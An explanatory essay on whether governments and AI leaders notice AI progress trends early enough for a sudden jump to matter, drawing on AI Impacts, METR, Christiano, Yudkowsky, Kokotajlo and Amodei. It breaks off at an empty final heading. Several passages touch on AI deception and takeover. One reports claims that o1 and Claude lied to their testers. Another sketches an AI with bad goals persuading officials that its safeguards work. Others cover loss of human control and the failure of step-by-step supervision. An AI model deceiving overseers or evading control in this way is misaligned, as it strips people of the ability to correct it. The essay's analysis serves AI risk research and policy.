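# Whether Policymakers and AI Leaders Notice Growth Trends Early Enough for a Sudden Jump in AI Progress to Matter

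## What counts as a jump, and why attention decides whether it matters

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about the shape of its progress as well as its speed. Some expect AI systems to keep improving along a path that anyone could sketch from past results. Others expect at least one sudden jump, when a new system performs far better than those results suggested. This matters to policymakers because laws, safety tests and emergency plans take months or years to prepare, and a jump would seem to leave no time for them. But a smooth, steep rise might catch governments and company leaders out just as much, so people who expect smooth progress may be wrong to worry less about surprise, as many of them do.

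Much of the argument developed in discussions of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It applies just as well to smaller milestones, which are easier to measure, such as the point at which an AI system can break into a company's network unaided.

### Measuring a jump

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a *discontinuity*, or jump, as an advance that puts a measure of progress well above what its past trend predicted. AI Impacts studies the history of technology for clues about AI, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The size of a jump is the number of years of past progress it equals. Computer chess had a modest jump in 2007, equal to a bit over five years of progress.

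AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example of how to calculate the size of a jump. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large.

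AI Impacts found ten events that produced a jump of more than a century against a clear earlier trend. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a message across the ocean. But AI Impacts looked where jumps seemed likely, so its 38 trends are little help in estimating how often an ordinary technology jumps, except that the true rate is probably lower. People also noticed AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the boom in modern AI, even though its error rate didn't jump by even ten years when judged against the previous two years of competition results.

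The size of a jump also depends on which curve one fits to the past trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time when measured against the Royal Navy's largest warships, if one expects ships to grow by a steady percentage each year. If one fits a curve whose percentage growth itself keeps rising, the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead. AI Impacts reports both figures and says it uses judgment in choosing how to extrapolate. Because a jump is a gap between what happened and what someone's curve led them to expect, two people with the same data can disagree about whether there was one.

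### A break, a steep trend and a short wait

"Fast takeoff" can mean a break from the trend, a steep trend, or a short time before very powerful systems arrive. People often conflate these, but each can easily happen without the others. The height of the tallest structure had grown very slowly since the pyramids when the Eiffel Tower jumped ahead by some 10,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The capacity of telecommunications links climbed from the telegraph to optical fibre without a single jump of ten years. The time until very powerful systems arrive depends on the distance left to cover as well as the slope, so a gentle trend that starts close to a dangerous level can get there before a steep one that starts far away.

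*Continuous but fast* progress is progress that stays on its trend where the trend is steep or steepening. The forum post *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* describes continuous progress as powerful AI arriving roughly when an extrapolation from past progress would predict, which could still be soon, with no single project jumping far ahead of all earlier ones. Another post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that a smooth takeoff would probably be quicker in calendar time than one with a late jump, because moderately capable AI systems would help build their successors for years beforehand instead of only near the end.

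Some consequences do depend on a break from the trend. AI Impacts lists three things that a jump makes more likely: one party gaining a *decisive strategic advantage* (a lead large enough to impose its will on all others), a single all-important deployment, and sudden surprises generally. It adds that the first two arguably require a large jump. Surprise doesn't require a jump, because even smooth growth can surprise people who weren't watching it or who extrapolated it incorrectly.

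A quantity grows *exponentially* if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, and its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. The best-known exponential in AI is the growth of the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a running record for software work in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on its tasks, runs each AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

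A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they manage. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are tidier than most paid work. The measure is still convenient for tracking change over time, because an exponential fits it well. METR found that a straight line fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much worse, and it has seen no sign of the levelling-off that would justify an S-shaped curve.

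The trend has steepened. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, but at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the speedup comes from a change in the test, since the older set of tasks gave 165 days since 2023. With either set, the pace picked up over several years and many models rather than in a jump by one model.

A case that is harder to classify came in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release widely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and put the model roughly 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump, but the ten-year threshold suits technologies like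 bridges and ships better than AI. When task length doubles every 131 days, seven months is enough for it to triple.

General ability also improved. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic's own index of capabilities rose as much in the two months before the announcement as it had earlier risen in six months, or in nearly nine, depending on how one fits the trend line. Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster pace would last. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned to the old trend, so the rise looked like a one-off jump.

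Then METR spent August to October examining Anthropic's internal data. By the company's index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, but the unreleased models rule that out. So for some months, the progress could look like a jump to people outside the company, while people inside had data showing a steeper curve.

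### One curve, two readers

Suppose a system handles 16-minute tasks today and handled 8-minute tasks eight months ago, and the level that matters is a full working day of 8 hours, or 480 minutes. (The 16 minutes is the UK AI Security Institute's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on hacking tasks at 80% success, from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Newer models can handle much longer tasks.)

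One reader extends a straight line. The system gained 8 minutes in eight months, or one minute a month. It has 464 minutes to go, so this reader expects it to get there in 464 months, or about 39 years, and decides to leave the matter to a later successor.

Another reader extends the doubling trend. Going from 16 minutes to 480 is a 30-fold increase, or log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 doublings. At eight months each, that takes about 39 months.

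If the doubling continues, the 8-hour system arrives in a little over three years, when the straight line puts the horizon at 55 minutes. Someone who applied the AI Impacts method to the straight-line forecast would record a jump of about 35 years, because 464 months of progress at the straight-line rate would have taken 39 months. They would see a sudden jump even though the horizon had kept doubling at the same rate.

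It may be more realistic to assume that the straight-line reader redraws the line through the latest two points every eight months, rather than drawing it once and not looking again for three years.

| Months from now | Time horizon | Straight-line forecast of the remaining wait | Actual remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 minutes | 464 months | 39 months |
| 8 | 32 minutes | 224 months | 31 months |
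| 16 | 64 minutes | 104 months | 23 months |
| 24 | 128 minutes | 44 months | 15 months |
| 32 | 256 minutes | 14 months | 7 months |

Diligence helps this reader only partly. Two years in, the reader has cut the forecast by a factor of ten but still believes that nearly four years remain, when the true figure is fifteen months. A government that needs two years to pass a law and set up an agency is then too late, even if it never ignored the data. Psychologists call this tendency to underestimate compounding growth, by extending it as if it were closer to a straight line, *exponential growth bias*.

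Now suppose a real jump happens and the 8-hour system appears tomorrow. The reader who trusted the doubling loses 39 months of warning, which could be serious. The straight-line reader loses the same 39 months but would have done nothing for most of them. Attention therefore decides whether a jump matters, because a jump removes warning time, which is valuable only to the extent that someone would have used it.

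The example oversimplifies in favor of smooth progress by treating the time horizon as what people care about. They care about effects, which can jump even when measured ability grows steadily. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on pressing global problems, makes this point about hacking in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He argues that straight benchmark lines don't rule out a huge change in practice, and cites the number of security fixes in the Firefox browser, which rose from 25 in January 2026 to 423 in April. He thinks society's response should depend on what the models can now do and where the trend is heading, not on how far one model stands above the last, though he allows that Mythos may have been what alerted people to a change already under way.

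### Three answers

Many people who expect smooth progress think that decision-makers will see it in time. They expect systems that can do one-hour and four-hour tasks to come before one that can do eight-hour tasks, and these earlier systems to make money, cause accidents and get into the news. Even people who forecast badly would then have reason to change their approach. If they are right, the main question is how likely a jump is, because only a jump could remove the intermediate systems that would serve as a warning.

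The opposing view is that decision-makers will miss the trend anyway, or take it seriously too late for it to help. On this view, most of them tend to project growth in a straight line rather than as continued doubling, and many never look at the chart. If so, the long dispute over jumps has little bearing on whether governments will be ready, and shortening the delay before they pay attention would be more useful.

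A more sceptical answer is that the trend is too uncertain to act on early, whether or not anyone notices it. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. Those bounds are nearly four doublings apart, and Lee concludes that the apparent speed-up of those months could be a statistical artifact. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the benchmarks themselves. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that, on the company's real work, the length of task its AI completes at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. An official who accepts this argument may know the doubling time and still decline to commit money or political capital based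 on a date derived from it.

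## The view that a steady trend would be seen in time

The best-known case for this view is "Takeoff speeds", an essay that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in February 2018. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for gradual progress earlier, in a 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Hanson predicted that AI would transform the world the way agriculture and industry did, through many inventions spread over decades or centuries. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats Christiano as Hanson's successor in this argument, but notes that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

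### AI that is merely very powerful

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss the essay passage by passage in a published conversation. The first premise of the essay's basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, since worse versions of things are usually easier to make. The second is that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic and military effects almost as large. Christiano thinks that people who expect a sudden takeoff mostly agree with him about what happens after superintelligence arrives but disagree about the years before it. In the sudden version, as he describes it, economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expects the world to pass through the middle of that range, probably over years rather than months.

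Paul Christiano proposes a test for gradual AI progress, which is that world output should double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 19% a year, which governments could hardly miss.

However, the test guarantees less warning than it seems to. An economy that grows by 3%, 3%, 30% and 45% in successive years has also doubled in four, and could double again in the fifth. Its statisticians would see nothing unusual in the first two years, which would leave them two years of warning before the fifth. The timescale is similar in Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, where AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and less than another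 year to become significantly superhuman. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually but which you still wouldn't want to ski down.

Christiano says little in the essay about attention itself. He infers that incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world where crazy things are already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". His premises support the claim that crazy things will be happening, but the claim that people will be freaking out also requires an assumption about how they react. Yudkowsky disputes that assumption, citing the leisurely official response to COVID-19.

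If people did react, they would do much of the safety work without prompting from those who worry about catastrophe. Companies selling capable but limited AI would find that it misled users or gamed its instructions, and they would assign engineers to fix this when customers complained. They would probably also find the simpler safety methods, such as using existing systems to help check a new system's answers to hard questions. A researcher worried about catastrophe should then look for the problems that companies will neglect, which requires predicting what will be obvious to whom, and when. If takeoff is sudden, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, and the people who already worry about it have to do most of the work.

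Some alignment researchers doubt that gradual progress would make the danger obvious. Companies have a reason to fix the faults that customers can see, and training a system on human approval tends to remove behavior that looks bad while leaving bad behavior that looks good. A social media company will change a feed that annoys its users, but it may never learn of harm that nobody traces to the feed. But people often take a possibility more seriously once they see it happen. Some became more worried about AI as they watched it get smarter, even though they had always accepted that it could. Small accidents might have the same effect on many more people.

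### How attention would smooth the curve

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to Christiano's view. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet they have nothing like nuclear power, even in a crude form. He answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, and that abilities that are not being selected for can change very quickly. AI companies are trying to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise more steadily.

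Competition gives companies a reason to release improvements one at a time. Suppose an AI product needs ten improvements, each of which costs $20 million and adds $100 million a year in sales. A company with no rivals could finish all ten before releasing anything, and its sales would then jump from zero to $1 billion a year. A company with rivals would want to sell the first improvement right away, because it would earn back its cost in under three months and waiting would mean losing that income and probably customers too. The public would then see ten smaller increases instead of one large one. As more well-funded people watch the trend, someone takes each step sooner, and a large gain is less likely to build up unnoticed.

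If the first nine improvements earn nothing until the tenth is in place, no rival gains by releasing early, and the product appears all at once however many companies are working on it. The argument therefore holds only if partial versions are worth having and people are paying attention.

AI Impacts uses similar reasoning against several arguments for a jump near AGI. If running AI on more hardware brings outsized gains, developers should be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time they get close, because they are unlikely to leave such an easy improvement until last. The ease of copying software doesn't create a jump by itself either. A new audio player can spread to many machines, but on each it replaces a slightly worse one.

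Early powered flight attracted so little of the world's research effort that the Wright brothers could work out the wing shapes, a light enough engine and a method of control in quick succession, and get well ahead of everyone else. But there were also few intermediate steps between a glider and a working aeroplane, so more investment might have brought the first flight forward without making progress look smooth.

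Nuclear weapons are a clearer case of a threshold, because lack of money wasn't the problem. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which summarizes the AI Impacts study, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and half that mass produces no explosion. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. Scientists also recognized the possibility so late that a huge project was already worthwhile, which left no long period of modest investment and modest bombs.

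AI developers now spend far too much for anyone to call the field neglected, so the remaining dispute is about whether AI capability jumps at some threshold. If a system were good at language, perception and learning but bad at managing its own thinking, Christiano would expect it to be quite useful. People who expect a jump tend to think it would be much less capable until it gained that last ability. Current AI systems are evidence for Christiano's view, since people pay a lot for them despite their very uneven abilities, though this doesn't rule out a later threshold.

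### Where past technologies jumped

The AI Impacts study offers a rough check on the investment argument. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team gathered around ninety suggestions for cases, some from a Facebook question, a Quora question and a bounty, and some from searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It then looked for data on natural measures related to each, and left out many suggestions for which it found none. Researchers measured each jump in years and called it "robust" if they judged it a clear break from an established trend.

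Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one robust jump of more than a century. On average, such jumps supplied 14% of a trend's total progress. Since the team was hunting for jumps, the comparison between kinds of measure is more informative than these totals:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of over 10 years | Of which over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 73 | 32 |
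| A technical feature, such as the intensity of a light source | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| A product's performance at its main job, such as cotton ginned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The counts include jumps that weren't robust, but they still roughly match what the investment argument predicts, because few people build a ship for its size. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Its makers wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and the altitude was incidental. Measures closer to what people wanted jumped much less. But six trends are too few to settle the matter, and Grace lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort into improving them directly.

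Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a difficult case for the argument. Physicists had thought their best theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers unexpectedly found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, which led to a rapid series of discoveries in similar materials. The largest jump, which AI Impacts puts at 140 years of progress, came in 1987, after those discoveries had begun. Attention from researchers seems to have helped cause that jump rather than make progress more gradual.

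Other jumps would have been less surprising to someone watching a different measure. Four of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps involved getting people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic faster. Aircraft improved for years after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, years of improvement showed up in the record at once, and they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

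The intercontinental missile of 1957 is an even better example. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The previous record, set by an aircraft, was 288 knots. As Grace points out, anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could plausibly have predicted the jump, but an analyst who tracked only Atlantic crossings would have had no warning. This is good evidence that paying attention to trends can help, provided that people know which trend to watch.

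Fifteen of the trends also had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace says this is a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, an official who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards. Outsiders could have made the mistake of waiting for the old trend to resume after Claude Mythos Preview.

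### Why a jump matters even to people who are watching

A sudden jump can still be harmful even if people see powerful AI coming, because some safety methods depend on capabilities growing in small steps. People can't reliably check the work of a system much more capable than they are. Some proposals address this by training a system that people can check, using it to help them check a slightly stronger one, and repeating the process. This works only if each supervisor can recognize the next system's faults.

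Suppose a supervisor can handle systems with up to twice its own time horizon. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours, as in the earlier example, then takes five steps. If developers get an 8-hour system straight after the 16-minute one, its time horizon is thirty times that of their best supervisor, and they must find some other way to give it the right goals, probably on the first attempt. Fast progress without a jump is less of a problem. If the doubling time were one month instead of eight, the five steps would still exist, but developers would have only about five months to get through them.

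Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether the smoothness of AI progress matters more than the calendar time it takes. Some say calendar time matters more, and think jumps are important mainly because they shorten it and make step-by-step supervision fail. Others answer that whether jumps occur determines which research programs can work, while the number of years has little effect. They allow that time might matter more for policy, but suspect that the right institutions still depend on whether to expect a jump. They seem right about research, since a method that needs intermediate systems can't work without them, however many years are available. They are less convincing about government, because a legislature that needs two years to pass a law gets little benefit from five small steps over five months.

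Jumps also affect who ends up with power. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks someone could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this is less likely than with one. It could happen if the leading companies stopped publishing their advances while still learning from everyone else's. A lead of six months or a year, which is fairly normal in technology, would become much more valuable once progress was fast enough.

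### What the view assumes about attention

People can notice a steady trend in time only if they can see the intermediate systems. A company that builds an AI good at AI research can use it internally straight away, without designing a product, finding customers or satisfying a regulator. Hospitals and schools will take longer to adopt AI of similar quality. If AI research is among the first jobs to be automated, progress could speed up inside a few companies while the rest of the economy looks fairly ordinary, and outsiders could again mistake a steeper curve for a jump.

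The view also depends on the right people paying attention. The investment argument gives good reason to expect this of investors and engineers, who can make money by being early, but not of ministers or legislators, who may suffer politically for acting on a danger that hasn't yet appeared. Investors who notice the trend also put more money into AI, which speeds up progress in Davidson's model, so the attention that makes the curve smoother may leave governments with less time.

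Finally, people have to treat the early effects as a sign of larger ones to come while they can still prepare. Nearly everyone would eventually notice if AI doubled the economy in four years. But on the growth path above (3%, 3%, 30%, 45%), an official who waited for a second unusual year to be sure would have no time left before the year in which the doubling was completed.

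## The view that even a steady trend will be noticed too late

People who hold the opposing view think most officials would behave like the one who waited for a second unusual year. They accept that AI may improve smoothly but doubt that this would help much, because they think people tend to respond to a danger once responding is socially acceptable, which can be long after the evidence is good enough.

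### Waiting for a signal that never comes

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. Someone reported the smoke in only three of these groups, whereas about 98% of groups would have reported it if each student had been as likely to act as a student alone (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98).

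Yudkowsky thinks each student wanted to look calm, glanced at the others to see if they were worried, and saw people who were also trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it gets people to leave because it creates *common knowledge*: everyone hears it, knows that the others hear it, and knows that nobody will look foolish for leaving.

He argues that nothing short of AGI itself will serve as such an alarm. After any impressive result, people can say that the task was easier than they had thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned at least as much about chess as about progress towards general intelligence. Experts can't settle the matter either, because they tend to judge how far away something is by how hard it seems to them now. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years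 away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

These examples concern breakthroughs rather than trends, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can date AGI more than a year or two ahead. But his argument about embarrassment applies even when the trend is clear. He asks readers who feel too uncertain to act to imagine that everyone agreed on the odds of AGI arriving by a certain date and on the right policy given those odds. If acting would then feel much easier, they were worried more about other people's opinions than about the date. An official could believe METR's doubling time and still not want to be the first in the ministry to propose an emergency law.

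### Acting without an alarm

Katja Grace, who wrote up AI Impacts' study of jumps, thinks people rarely need an alarm. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) replies to Yudkowsky that even real alarms often fail. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even when a fire alarm rang. Grace thinks people usually escape danger through a gradual exchange, in which someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person gets up to look, and whoever leaves first makes leaving less embarrassing for the next.

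Biologists held the Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA after a few of them became worried about certain experiments. Other scientists opposed this group to the end. Several countries banned CFCs after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Grace knows of no single moment in either case that made it acceptable to worry.

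These cases refute the idea that people do nothing without an alarm, but they don't show that people usually act in time. Grace thinks that social pressure slows the growth of concern, and she admits that the usual process isn't obviously good enough for AI. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* sees little evidence that people are good at coordinating before a disaster, citing COVID-19, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The speed of the danger also matters. Three years of growing debate may be quick enough for a chemical that thins the ozone layer over decades, but if AI's time horizon doubles every eight months, it grows more than twenty-fold in that time.

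Students who ignored the smoke said they had decided it was steam or smog, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Most didn't say they had been hiding their fear. Officials who put off acting on AI might be just as sincere, so telling them to be braver probably wouldn't help much.

Grace's more practical suggestion is to have people write cautious rules before the emergency. Students leave a dormitory when the alarm rings partly because the university requires it, and nobody thinks they are cowards for obeying. A government could decide now what it will do once an AI system can do a full day's hacking unaided. But someone would still have to take the trend seriously early enough to write the rule.

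### Getting used to each step

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, drew ridicule when he claimed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a wider pattern. The most easily alarmed person raises a concern too early, and others rightly dismiss it. They then keep dismissing it after the technology has improved, because everyone already considers the concern silly.

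Yudkowsky and Soares say this is happening with deception. According to them, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude have lied to the researchers testing them, which people used to say would be a warning sign, and the world did nothing. That last claim is an exaggeration, because AI companies and government institutes now test new models for deception. But an event can be less shocking if it first happens in a weak system that can't do much harm.

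People can also get used to a fast pace. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI to a racing car that looks like a flash to someone beside the track, whether it is going 150 or 400 miles an hour. Exponential growth is easy to get used to because each doubling looks like the one before. Someone who checks every eight months would find each time that AI can handle tasks twice as long as before. If the length of those tasks jumped from 16 minutes to 8 hours overnight, it would make headlines, but the same rise over three years might not.

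If this view is right, a jump could give policymakers more warning than a smooth trend would, because people would notice it. Claude Mythos Preview may be an example. It was only about seven months ahead of trend, but it seems to have alarmed people who had paid little attention to years of steady gains. A jump helps only if it is small and comes early, since one that goes straight past the dangerous level leaves no time to act on the warning.

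### A smooth curve with little usable time

A trend can also be smooth for years and then speed up, leaving people very little time when they most need it. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page by Issa Rice on Issawiki, describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually until it is somewhat below human-level general intelligence, then crosses a threshold and improves extremely quickly. The first part looks like Christiano's gradual takeoff and the second like Yudkowsky's sudden one. Rice suspects that Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky is mostly talking about what happens after the threshold.

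Rice grants that policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond to it during the gradual part, so this scenario doesn't by itself support the claim that they will notice too late. But their early work may be of little use later, because the safety methods developed for earlier systems could stop working if general AI is very different from them.

Suppose AI progress is gradual for six years and then fast for three months. A government that spent the six years writing good rules for chatbots and image generators might have only the three months to deal with the system that matters most. It would have done much better to spend some of the six years preparing for systems that didn't exist yet, but that is hard if officials judge AI by what it can do now.

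### Watching the wrong curve

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks an economic boom may come too late to help, even if everyone notices it. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* focuses on the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, possibly years before any catastrophe. More capable AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth in GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces). But different abilities might cause each, with different delays, so there is no strong reason to expect them to happen at the same time.

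He gives several reasons why the point of no return could come first. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to replace a lot of human labor, so it has to be cheaper than people. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't do that, but it might still be worth the money to a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist. Growth also requires new products and factories, which can take years to develop and build, while Hernán Cortés took only two years to conquer Mexico. And instead of conquering anyone, an AI with bad goals might only need to persuade officials that its safeguards work and that the researchers asking for more are paranoid, which many respected people would probably be saying already.

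European expansion is a rough historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. But world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy. It shows that power can shift long before growth accelerates, but not how often that happens.

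GDP growth would be a late warning sign even without a takeover. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of output and doubles every year. It adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. After four years AI's output has grown sixteen-fold, but it has never added a full percentage point to annual growth, and a statistician could attribute the extra growth to normal variation. New general-purpose technologies can even slow growth at first, because companies have to pay to reorganize around them.

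Christiano still expects growth to speed up before the point of no return, because he thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than past products and so will have time to deploy each generation before a much better one appears. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen and says his own arguments aren't conclusive. But they do make Christiano's test less reassuring. If output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, people get some warning of the one-year doubling, but that warning may come after the point of no return.

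This is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on national growth figures than for the broader claim that economic effects will give warning. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better gauge than GDP. In one of his scenarios, everyone is alarmed by very profitable AI systems while GDP still looks ordinary. So investors might get a useful warning from the economy, but a finance ministry that waited for the growth figures would not.

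### Treebeard

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the AI industry's best-known version of this view in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compares governments to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years, which is about as long as Congress can take to act on a single issue.

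Amodei says that he and others could see where the exponential was heading, but most policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time and saw it as another consumer app or cryptocurrency. This is a worse mistake than extending a straight line, because it assumes almost no growth. He thinks that Mythos and other recent evidence have made AI's power undeniable and that policymakers are becoming more willing to act, but he worries that their first steps are at least a year behind. At METR's time-horizon doubling time of 131 days, a year is about 2.8 doublings, so rules a year out of date suit systems with about a seventh of the current time horizon.

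Amodei also says that powerful AI, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is likely if current trends last another year or two. Yudkowsky had expected that it might become acceptable to say AGI was even ten years away only when AGI was very close. Either Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about what people would be willing to say, or AGI is about as close as Amodei thinks.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a large financial interest in AI policy. He wants the government to require outside testing of the most advanced models and to be able to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using fear as marketing. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor David Sacks has called the strategy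 "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic is using fear to get rules that only it can easily follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei could still be right about policymakers, but it makes sense to check his account against what governments did.

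He also concedes that good rules would have been hard to design even if governments had wanted them, which is awkward for the view. AI's most serious effects had not yet appeared, and nobody knew exactly what form they would take. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei says a fixed list of requirements is very likely to direct most effort to things that turn out to matter little, while missing some of the biggest risks. He had mixed feelings about a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks for this reason, and in 2025 Anthropic backed laws that required transparency instead. So some of the people who saw the trend most clearly also chose to wait before asking for stricter rules. If more officials had noticed it, they might have passed transparency laws sooner, but perhaps not good safety standards.

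Amodei has since taken a firmer position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he says companies should also agree on standards voluntarily, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. In November he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Slowing AI down would give governments more time even if they reacted as slowly as before.

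### Whether lateness is the rule and whether it lasts

A list of disasters that people ignored can't show that they usually respond too late, because dangers that someone dealt with early are much less memorable. The list should also include those early responses, such as the ones to ozone depletion and recombinant DNA. The harm from a delay also depends on how fast the danger grows, so a five-year delay may do little harm if the danger takes fifty years to grow, but not if it takes three.

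Supporters of this view must also show that people would still respond too late after the evidence becomes clear. Suppose officials ignore AI systems that can do 16-minute and one-hour tasks, but take the trend seriously once a system can do two-hour tasks. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, they still have sixteen months before an eight-hour system arrives. A jump straight to eight hours would matter a lot because it would remove those sixteen months.

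Yudkowsky expects people to keep reacting too late because of what he calls the law of continued failure. If a country is careless enough to protect bank accounts with nine-digit passwords, he doesn't expect it to become careful after thieves steal a hundred million of them. A country able to react well to the theft would already have chosen better passwords. This is too strong as a general law, because countries that had allowed CFCs banned them after the 1976 report. Amodei doesn't seem to believe it either, since he says Treebeard is now waking up.

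One test of this view is whether the gap of at least a year that Amodei describes shrinks as the evidence gets clearer. If it does, a steady trend gives useful warning in its later stages, and a jump could still do great harm by skipping those stages. If governments stay a year behind while AI's doubling time gets shorter, they will fall further behind the technology each year, even without a jump.

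## The view that the trend is too uncertain to act on early

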